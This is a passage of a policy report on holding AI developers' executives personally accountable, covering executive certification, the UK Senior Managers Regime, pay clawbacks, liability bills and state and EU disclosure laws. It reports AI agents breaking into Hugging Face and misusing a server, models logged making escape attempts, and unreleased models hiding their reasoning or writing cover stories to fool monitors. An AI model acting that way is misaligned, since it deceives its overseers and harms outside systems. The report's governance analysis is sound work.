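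A second, shorter certification carries criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly signs a false one faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to twenty years and $5 million if the act was wilful. Separately, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives must return their bonuses and profits from share sales for the twelve months after the false accounts came out. Courts have applied this rule even to executives who did nothing wrong.

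Prosecutors rarely use the criminal penalties. The first chief executive they charged under them was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had inflated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Despite Scrushy's signature, prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. He said the finance chiefs had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

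*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviews more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It concludes that financial reporting seems to have improved, but that nobody can say how much the act contributed, because so much else changed at the same time. The effect of having executives sign the accounts is even less clear. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that share prices hardly reacted when executives of large companies first certified their accounts under oath in August 2002. Hirtle (2003) found small share-price gains for banks, whose accounts are unusually hard for outsiders to judge.

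The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may have led executives to replace one kind of manipulation with another. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, managers manipulated accounting estimates less but more often changed how they ran the business to hit their targets, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An AI executive who had to certify test results might respond similarly by ordering fewer difficult tests.

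### What an AI executive could certify

A chief financial officer can certify a company's accounts because accountants largely agree on what correct accounts look like. AI developers have not agreed on what a safe model looks like, so a chief executive asked to certify that a model is safe would have to refuse, guess, or sign a statement that lawyers had qualified so heavily that it meant nothing.

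The chief executive could still certify facts about a new release: that the company ran every test its safety framework requires on the version it is releasing, that the published results leave out no failures, that the directors have seen all written objections, and that he knows of no condition the company has broken. In the hypothetical release, the board's safety committee forbade a launch until safeguards failed less than one time in two hundred, but the chief executive later launched when they failed one time in fifty. If he had been required to sign this certificate, he would have had to either admit that or lie about it in a signed statement.

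Regulators have required narrower certificates of this kind for technology. Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that Facebook is complying with its privacy programme, and he faces civil and criminal penalties if he signs falsely. New York's financial regulator requires the top executive and the head of security at each company it supervises to certify every year that the company materially complied with the regulator's cybersecurity rules, or to acknowledge where it did not. AI certificates should also let executives acknowledge non-compliance, because an executive who cannot honestly certify something needs an alternative to lying or resigning.

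SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required the chief technology officer of each AI developer it covered, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. Legislators removed the criminal penalty for perjury in August, and the governor vetoed the bill in September. SB 53, which replaced it, does not require an executive's signature.

Critics usually complain that certificates produce defensive paperwork. Executives who have to sign tend to ask their deputies to sign first, and the deputies do the same with their own. At Sarbanes-Oxley companies this can take up a good deal of staff time, although a refusal to sign sometimes reveals a problem. An AI developer could limit the paperwork by asking for signatures only from people who saw the evidence themselves. That evidence also has to exist, and *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer,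 2026) argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time and independent verification.

### The Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers because committees had made the decisions and nobody was clearly responsible for them. Four years after the bank HBOS collapsed, they had fined only one of its executives. The parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines model proposed the Senior Managers Regime as a remedy. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019.

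The regulator must approve a bank's chief executive, finance chief and head of risk before they start the job. Each senior manager has a *statement of responsibilities* that lists what they are responsible for, and the bank keeps a map showing that the statements together leave no gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulator can look up which manager was responsible for that area.

To hold the manager responsible for a breach, the regulator has to prove that he did not take the steps that someone in his position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it. The regulator considers what he knew or should have known at the time, and whether he checked the work he delegated. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped that requirement before it took effect.

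In the regime's first seven years, regulators publicly fined two senior bankers under its rules. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system that locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca relied on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. His case is the closer parallel to AI companies, because a head of safety also relies on what other people say about systems she did not build.

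Two fines in seven years could mean that the regime deters misconduct or that regulators find it hard to use. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have an obvious incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer, but this one is plausible because writing down who is responsible for what can help a bank even if regulators never fine anyone.

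In July 2025 the UK Treasury and regulators proposed halving the administrative burden of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, partly by cutting the number of roles that need advance approval and replacing the yearly certification of more junior staff. The proposals kept senior managers' statements of responsibilities and their personal duty.

Australia and Ireland have adopted similar regimes for finance. Britain has also applied part of the idea to internet companies. Under the Online Safety Act of 2023, the regulator Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's demands for information. Prosecutors can charge that manager if the company doesn't comply and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent this.

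### A statement for a head of safety

A frontier developer could write these statements before any law requires them. The draft statement below is for the head of safety at the company in the hypothetical release. That company also has a chief risk officer.

| Item | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Reporting line | Reports to the chief executive. May speak to the chair of the board's safety committee at any time without permission. |
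| Responsible for | Choosing and running the tests that the safety framework requires. Building the safeguards. Reporting results accurately and on time, including what the tests did not cover. |
| Powers | May postpone any release or internal deployment for five working days. Controls the testing budget. |
| Must tell the chair within 24 hours | Any missed safety threshold. Any plan to launch in breach of a committee condition. Any refusal of the staff, money or computing power that a required test needs. |
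| Not responsible for | The decision to release (chief executive). Independent retesting (chief risk officer). Permission for staff to use models without safeguards (head of research). |
| Records | Keeps original test reports, later changes and written objections for seven years. |
| Handover | Gives her successor a signed list of unsolved problems. |
| Signed by | Head of safety, chief executive, chair of the safety committee. |

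Suppose an executive learns on Monday that the chief executive will launch on Thursday with the failure rate still at one in fifty. She postpones the launch and calls the chair that afternoon, but the chief executive orders the engineers to go ahead anyway. Because she took reasonable steps, only the chief executive has to answer for the launch.

Now suppose she argues with him about the release, loses, and tells nobody. He would still have to answer for the release because it was his decision. She would also have to answer for staying silent, since she had a duty to call the chair and a power she did not use.

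The head of safety is harder to judge if the launch meets the committee's condition but, a month later, users writing in Korean get past the safeguards because her team tested only in English. If her report disclosed that limit and she had asked for money to test other languages, whoever refused the money has more to explain than she does. If most competitors tested in twenty languages and she never raised the issue, she probably failed. No settled standard exists for what a competent head of safety does, so early cases would depend heavily on what other developers were doing at the time.

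These cases also show that the statement should not make her responsible for "ensuring that models are safe", because she would then be at fault in all three. The chief executive can wait out the five-day power, so the committee has to be able to meet within five days.

A badly written statement makes scapegoating easier, and specialists seem particularly at risk. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of covering up a data breach, but prosecutors never charged the chief executive he had worked for. Any developer that writes a statement for its head of safety should therefore also write one for its chief executive, listing the release decision first.

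Good candidates may also turn the job down. Many security chiefs were alarmed in 2023 when the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the head of security at the software company SolarWinds for fraud. A judge threw out most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025. AI safety researchers have plenty of other offers, and some would not want to risk years in court. Developers could reassure them by paying their legal costs and limiting their duties to things they control. British banks still recruit executives under a reasonable steps test, which suggests that the test does not deter everyone.

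### Pay and clawbacks

Microsoft has one of the clearest links between executive pay and safety, in this case cybersecurity. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into US officials' email through its systems, and a government review board concluded in April 2024 that the company could have prevented it. Microsoft then tied a third of the individual-performance part of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay that year still rose 63%, to $79 million, because most of it was stock.

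None of the other large AI developers appears to have published a comparable formula for AI safety. Bonuses would have little effect on founders anyway. Each Anthropic founder's roughly 240 million shares were worth about $23 billion at the first-day closing price. A $5 million penalty is about 0.02% of that, while an early launch that raised the share price by 1% would make each founder about $230 million richer. Under the founders' pledges, four-fifths of that gain would go to charity, but the rest would be about nine times the penalty. Pay is likely to have more influence on hired managers, such as a head of product whose bonus depends on a launch date.

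Measuring safety is the harder problem. The simplest measure is a count of incidents, which is easiest to improve by reporting fewer of them. The oil rig operator Transocean gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed eleven people, because the company had done well on its injury statistics. At an AI developer, if the head of research loses money for every escape attempt by a model that his team logs, the team will soon log fewer.

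A better formula would tie pay to measures that people can't improve by keeping quiet, such as how quickly a team reports problems, how many overdue fixes it completes, and whether outside testers can reproduce its results. It should never reduce anyone's pay because they reported an incident. The board's safety committee should set the score, with advice from internal audit, because the score affects the chief executive's own pay.

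Companies can also take money back later. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to recover executives' bonuses when corrected accounts show that the bonuses were too high, even if the executives were not at fault. The rule does not cover safety, but boards can write broader recovery terms, or clawbacks, into executives' contracts. After Wells Fargo staff trying to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or cancelled more than $130 million of two executives' pay. An AI developer's clawback should apply when someone hides a test result or breaks a board condition, but not to every accident, because that would give executives a reason to hide accidents.

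Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements used the threat of lost pay to keep former employees from criticising the company. Those who refused to promise not to criticise it risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, and dropped it after the terms became public.

### Dismissal

A board can dismiss an executive without a new law or a way to measure safety, and the threat of dismissal works even on people too rich to care about a bonus. But boards tend to dismiss executives late and with generous payouts. Boeing's directors removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, nine months after the second 737 MAX crash, and he left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits.

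Executives usually keep much of their unvested stock unless the company dismisses them for "cause", which contracts tend to define as something like fraud or a serious crime. Launching a model against a board condition might not qualify. A board that wants its conditions obeyed should add such launches to the definition when it hires an executive, who is unlikely to agree to the change later.

A dismissed AI executive can move to a competitor within days, as Microsoft's offer to Sam Altman in 2023 showed. British banks must ask for references covering a senior candidate's past six years, including any findings of misconduct, and regulators can ban someone from the industry. Frontier developers could exchange similar references voluntarily, but a founder starting a new company would not need one.

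### Proposals to hold AI executives liable

Calls for personal liability grew louder in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into several outside systems. Vermont senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for prosecuting AI chief executives "when their products break the law". Economist Dean Baker (2026) similarly argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* that existing criminal law is enough if prosecutors are willing to use it, and that AI executives need to know they could go to jail.

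Existing law may not hold executives liable for what an AI agent does. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). If an agent breaks into a website and nobody at the company knew, there may be no person with the necessary intent. Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, which would remove the need to prove fault.

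Since the 1975 Supreme Court case *United States v. Park*, prosecutors have been able to convict a manager under American food and drug law if he had the authority to prevent a violation, without proving that he knew about it. Blue Bell's former chief executive pleaded guilty to a minor offence under the same law in 2023 and paid $100,000. Tsetis proposes a narrower rule for AI, which would penalise leaders who release systems they know to be seriously risky, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

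Most federal bills put the penalties on companies. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue over harm from AI systems under product liability law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The GUARD Act would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026 (Office of Sen. Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

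Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call reported that Hawley had described the bill two days earlier as covering reckless design by AI companies and reckless use by their customers. A company can be guilty of recklessness without any one executive being guilty, so the bill might not change much for individuals.

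The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to a personal duty. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or directs someone else to, could go to prison for up to ten years and pay up to $1 million per violation. A chief executive who told engineers to ignore the order would risk these penalties, and so would engineers who knowingly obeyed.

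The bill requires much less of executives when there is no emergency. The outside auditor signs the yearly audit of the company's safety framework, but no executive has to certify anything. The auditor must assess whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power, so the audit would at least reveal whether the head of safety lacked authority. In the hypothetical release, the chief executive who launched at one in fifty would face no personal penalty under the bill, because he defied his board rather than a government order.

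Congress has moved slowly on AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service).

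## What companies publish about safety governance, and what they should

Outsiders can respond to a broken safety condition only if they know it existed. In the hypothetical release, the chief executive launched the model while its safeguards still failed more often than the board's safety committee had allowed. Laws in California, New York and the European Union would require the company to disclose much about how it tested the model, but none clearly requires it to publish the committee's condition or name the person who ignored it.

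### Three disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has covered the most capable models since August 2025, and its Code of Practice supplies the details.

| | California | New York | EU act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
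| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | The safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, plus a state list of registered developers | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
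| What only officials get | Summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The same | The full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and anything another law protects | The same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
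| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

The California Legislature listed ten subjects that a published framework must cover. Only two concern who makes decisions. One is how the developer reviews test results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, and the other is the "internal governance practices" that ensure it follows the framework. A company could cover both in a paragraph without naming a person or a committee. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the act sets no particular standards for these disclosures and simply requires developers to explain what they do.

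New York's law closely resembles California's because the state rewrote it to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Some of New York's wording is still stricter. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires them to describe how the developer "approaches" it.

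Signatories to the EU's code send the European Commission's AI Office their full framework, including how they divide responsibility for risk, but they can leave most of that out of the summary they publish.

Under SB 53, the company in the hypothetical release would have to summarise its biological weapons tests and their results, but it would not have to mention the committee. Saying that the committee had *approved* the release would break the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how the company follows its framework or manages catastrophic risk. Saying that the committee had *reviewed* it would be literally true, and the company's lawyers could argue that it misled nobody. The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. Still, saying nothing about the committee avoids any risk of misdescribing it, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep governance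 out of system cards.

Developers decide for themselves which redactions are necessary. Both state laws require them to describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. An attorney general who doubted a redaction could therefore ask for that version.

### Reports that only officials see

In California, developers send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They can choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office, while in New York the office that runs the RAISE Act must approve the change. Both states exempt these summaries from public records requests.

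Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four kinds require an actual death, injury or catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. No one was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so that incident would probably count only as deception. Lawyers could dispute this because the agents were taking a hacking test, though the test was not meant to make them deceive OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit against the company over its cybersecurity incidents in November.

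The length of the reporting deadline matters. OpenAI's on-call staff discovered on 27 June that agents were misusing an internal server. If that had counted as a reportable incident, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face. If New York's law had also been in force, its 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, four days before the agents crashed the server. New York's 72-hour period also starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so staff can't delay the report by continuing to investigate.

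The EU's code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because a breach can still spread. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day deadline.

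The public will see very little of the incident information that developers report to the states. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents from January 2027, and an office in New York must do the same from January 2028, but both must anonymize and combine the information. There are so few large developers that a report may have to be vague to keep them anonymous.

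New York also requires developers to register. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more. OpenAI, which had not gone public by November 2026, would have to name its Foundation. Anthropic would not have to name Amazon or Google, although it already names them in its prospectus.

### What a violation costs

In both states, only the state attorney general can seek the penalties. The original RAISE Act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

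The smallest developer with the full set of duties has just over $500 million in annual revenue, or about $125 million a quarter. A $1 million penalty is 0.8% of that quarterly revenue, and 0.01% for a developer with $10 billion a quarter. If a new model brings in $10 million a day, delaying its launch by a week costs seventy times the maximum penalty for launching in breach of the framework. Under the EU's limit of 3% of annual revenue, a company with revenue of $10 billion every quarter could owe $1.2 billion.

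California's penalty probably matters less than the help that a breach of law gives to shareholders with an oversight claim against the directors.

### Federal preemption

Federal law can override state law, and the Trump administration wants a single national standard. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with this goal. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the administration's tools as Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to states' broadband funding. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order; that takes a court or Congress.

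New York signed its law eight days after the order and has continued preparing to enforce it. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that developers could register from 10 November and that a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. A week later, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

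Congress is the bigger threat to these laws. A House draft would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks, but would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Its sponsors are Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, in exchange for a duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

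A federal law could improve disclosure, since developers would have one set of forms and the federal government can handle classified information. But it could also replace the state rules with weaker ones. Both state laws already offer a compromise on incident reporting by letting officials accept reports made under a federal rule that is at least as strict.

### From Seoul to compulsory frameworks

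Developers had promised most of this before any law required it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set limits on the risk they would tolerate. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

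The Seoul commitments also covered governance. Signatories promised to assign roles and responsibilities for safety, and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also promised to share more detail with governments. Several companies missed the deadline, which carried no penalty. The commitments still influenced later law, and the subjects listed in SB 53 overlap heavily with theirs. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published frameworks but that their reporting was not consistent enough.

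A voluntary framework is only as firm as the company's willingness to keep it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have rewritten theirs.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their commitments

In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model. Anthropic recorded the change in its framework's list of changes. The new rule is reasonable in that stopping a determined insider is very hard. But changing the standard about a week before it took effect makes it look as though Anthropic was fitting the standard to what it could do.

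The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models beyond certain capabilities unless adequate safeguards were ready. It replaced that promise with a set of measures it would take regardless of what its competitors did, and a more demanding set that it recommended for the whole industry. This weakened its commitment to stop, which Anthropic defended by arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, which gave readers more information about those risks.

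Under the framework then in force, the change needed approval from Anthropic's board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, but did not disclose the trustees' advice or whether any director had objected, although this was probably the most important decision about the framework since the company first wrote it.

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability and added a rule allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's announcement explained these changes but did not report a vote by the board's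 safety committee.

OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It introduced reviews before internal use and now requires written safety arguments. A spokesperson said these changes could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*).

SB 53 now requires large developers that materially change their framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. A developer could therefore loosen a rule, launch a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. The report it publishes at launch must summarise how it followed the framework, so a careful reader might notice signs of the change, but would have to compare the report with a published framework that was already out of date. The act does not require the justification to say who approved the change.

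### What companies should disclose

Governance disclosure has several audiences. Customers and the public need to know whether a company kept its promises. Regulators need enough detail to step in, and auditors need the original records to check whether the public version is true. The table matches nine kinds of information to these audiences based on their needs.

| Item | Who needs it most | What it lets them check | Where it belongs |
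|---|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Regulators, courts, shareholders | Who has to explain a release that goes wrong | Public |
| Committee members and powers | Shareholders, journalists | Whether the members are independent and can stop a launch | Public |
| Thresholds and conditions | Customers, researchers | Whether the model met limits set before the test | Limits and results public, test material with regulators and evaluators |
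| Exceptions | Regulators, auditors | How often the company waives its own rules, and for whom | Number and reasons public, details with regulators |
| Dissent | Auditors, directors | Whether anyone answered the objections | Vote count public, full text with auditors |
| Internal deployment | Regulators, legislators | Whether staff use models that the company would not release | Summary public, details with regulators |
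| Incidents | Other developers, regulators | Whether the same failure is about to happen elsewhere | Regulators within days, public once the weakness is fixed |
| Audit scope | Anyone who relies on the audit | What the auditor did not examine | Public |
| Changes to commitments | Employees, customers, regulators | Whether the company loosened a rule just as it began to matter | Public, before the change takes effect |

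A name is more useful than a job title because companies reorganise. If the head of research approves a release in March and leaves in June, her successor can honestly say that he knows nothing about it. Companies should publish only senior executives' names, since naming a junior tester would expose her to abuse and tell outsiders little about who had the power to decide.

Disclosing a committee's powers matters more than disclosing its membership. A useful disclosure would state which decisions must go to the committee, whether management has to wait for its answer, how many times in the past year it delayed or refused something, and how long the delays lasted. Outsiders could then judge the significance of the two delays that OpenAI's committee requested.

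A threshold or a board's condition is informative only if the company published it before testing the model. Otherwise the company can set the limit just above the result. Companies should also publish how many attempts the testers made, because a clean result from a small test proves little.

Exceptions are the easiest item to report and among the most revealing. Disclosing that "forty employees used the model without safeguards for five weeks" doesn't help an attacker. If the number rises to four hundred in the next report and two thousand in the one after that, exceptions have become routine.

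Companies should disclose the scope of an audit on a separate line, because "independently audited" can mean very different things. Under two laws that California passed in September 2026, a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A developer could pass such an audit while an outside tester was still finding ways past its safeguards.

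When a company changes a commitment, it should publish the old wording, the new wording, the reasons, the names of those who approved the change and any model it affects. Giving 30 days' notice would let employees, customers and regulators object before the change takes effect. Companies sometimes need to change a rule faster, for example because it turns out to be dangerous. They could tighten a rule immediately, or loosen it with the safety committee's written approval.

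Most of this would fit in a short statement in the system card. For the hypothetical release, with an invented name for the chief executive, it might read:

> David Marsh, chief executive, approved this release on 30 March 2027. The model can help novices make biological weapons, and our framework requires safeguards that reliably block such help. In 1,000 attempts in the last week of March, the safeguards failed 20 times. On 9 March, the board's safety committee forbade release until the safeguards failed in fewer than 5 of every 1,000 attempts. The model does not meet that condition, and the committee has not waived it. On 4 March, our internal review group voted five to two to postpone the release. We have given the test prompts to the state regulator and left them out of this report.

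No company would volunteer this, which is a good reason to make the form compulsory, with a line for each item. A chief executive who has broken a condition would then have to disclose it or publish a false statement. They might instead wait until the model meets the condition, which would be the best result.

New York could introduce such a form without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's emergency office has no comparable power, so the legislature would have to amend SB 53.

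### The case for secrecy

Developers are right that some safety information is dangerous to publish. For example, people could use a list of prompts that get past a safeguard to misuse the model. Even from the failure rate in David Marsh's statement, an attacker could learn that repeated attempts are likely to work, since at one failure in fifty, a hundred independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of at least one success. But he could discover this himself in an afternoon, and the company can detect and block people who try that many times. If the developer still thinks the rate is too risky to publish, it can give the rate to the regulator and publish only whether the model met the condition. Although the risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold methods, it is a poor reason to withhold who made the decision.

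Publishing security details can also help attackers. An intelligence agency could use information about which staff can copy a model and which logs are incomplete. A company that is late in repairing a logging gap should therefore tell its board and the regulator first, and the public after the repair is finished. But companies could keep delaying publication by waiting for another repair. Security researchers commonly set a 90-day limit when they report software flaws. A similar fixed limit, perhaps also 90 days, would force companies to publish or ask the regulator for more time.

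Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold governance information. Competitors can learn something from a model's size, training methods or next launch date, but they gain little from directors' names or the result of a vote. However, developers judge their own redactions, and a lawyer who wants to remove an embarrassing sentence can usually find a commercial reason. An auditor should compare the public version with the original and report how many redactions were unjustified.

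The most serious objection to disclosure is that people speak less freely when they expect outsiders to read their words. A tester may soften a warning, and a director may save her doubts for a phone call. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and the Fed later agreed to publish them after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members then voiced less disagreement in meetings. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, also found signs of conformity among less experienced members, but thought that those members' better preparation probably outweighed it.

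On the day of a decision, the Fed publishes how each member voted, but it withholds the transcript for five years. AI developers could do something similar by publishing the vote count when they release a model and giving the written objections to auditors. This would keep dissenters' wording private while making it hard to pretend that nobody had dissented. Dissenters would still face some pressure, because colleagues in a group of seven will know who they were, and a chief executive who dislikes published splits may choose a more agreeable group.

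The compromise of giving everything sensitive to officials works only if they read the reports and act on them. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors. Depositors and investors had not seen them because bank supervision is confidential. That secrecy had a justification, since publishing the findings might have started the run on the bank earlier. AI developers don't have depositors who can withdraw all their money in a day, so the argument for keeping regulators' warnings secret is weaker for them.

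New York's AI oversight office will have to read technical risk summaries from some of the world's richest companies. It made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). States could pool their expertise if they could share the reports safely. Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators (2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

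Confidential oversight also prevents the public from judging the overseers. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog has sued the Trump administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. Regulators could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many reports they received, how many they questioned and how many led to a change, without revealing their contents.

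### Models that stay inside the company

Release triggers most public disclosure, so disclosure rules work worst for models that developers don't release. In November 2026 Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The companies had found the models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

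If that account is accurate, SB 53 would not have required a system card for any of these models, because a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes it available to a third party. The company's published framework must explain how it manages risk from internal use, but only in general terms, so it doesn't have to mention any particular model. The state's emergency office should have received the company's confidential summaries of any risk assessments. Duties under EU law mostly begin when a company puts a model on the market, and a model used purely for internal research may fall outside them.

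Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model evaded its monitors this way in ordinary use, the developer might have had to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Nobody outside the companies and the state government would know whether the developer had reported it. The public found out about the behavior because employees were worried enough to talk to a reporter, but the public got no names, dates or test results.

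An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security work. Outsiders would want to know about decisions like this, and they would learn more if Anthropic said how long the delay lasted, who ordered it and what had to be ready before training could resume.

Disclosure should start when use starts. A developer could have to publish a notice within 30 days of giving a model to more than a hundred employees, or of letting it work on the company's own code without close supervision, if the model scores higher on dangerous-capability tests than anything the company has released. The notice would state:

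- which thresholds in the framework the model has reached
- roughly how many people and automated agents use it, and whether they use it for AI research
- which safeguards required for a public release are missing
- who approved the use, and whether the board's safety committee reviewed it
- how often staff have had to stop it

The hundred-employee limit is arbitrary, and a developer could stay just below it. The condition about unsupervised work on the company's code matters more, because a few people can run thousands of agents.

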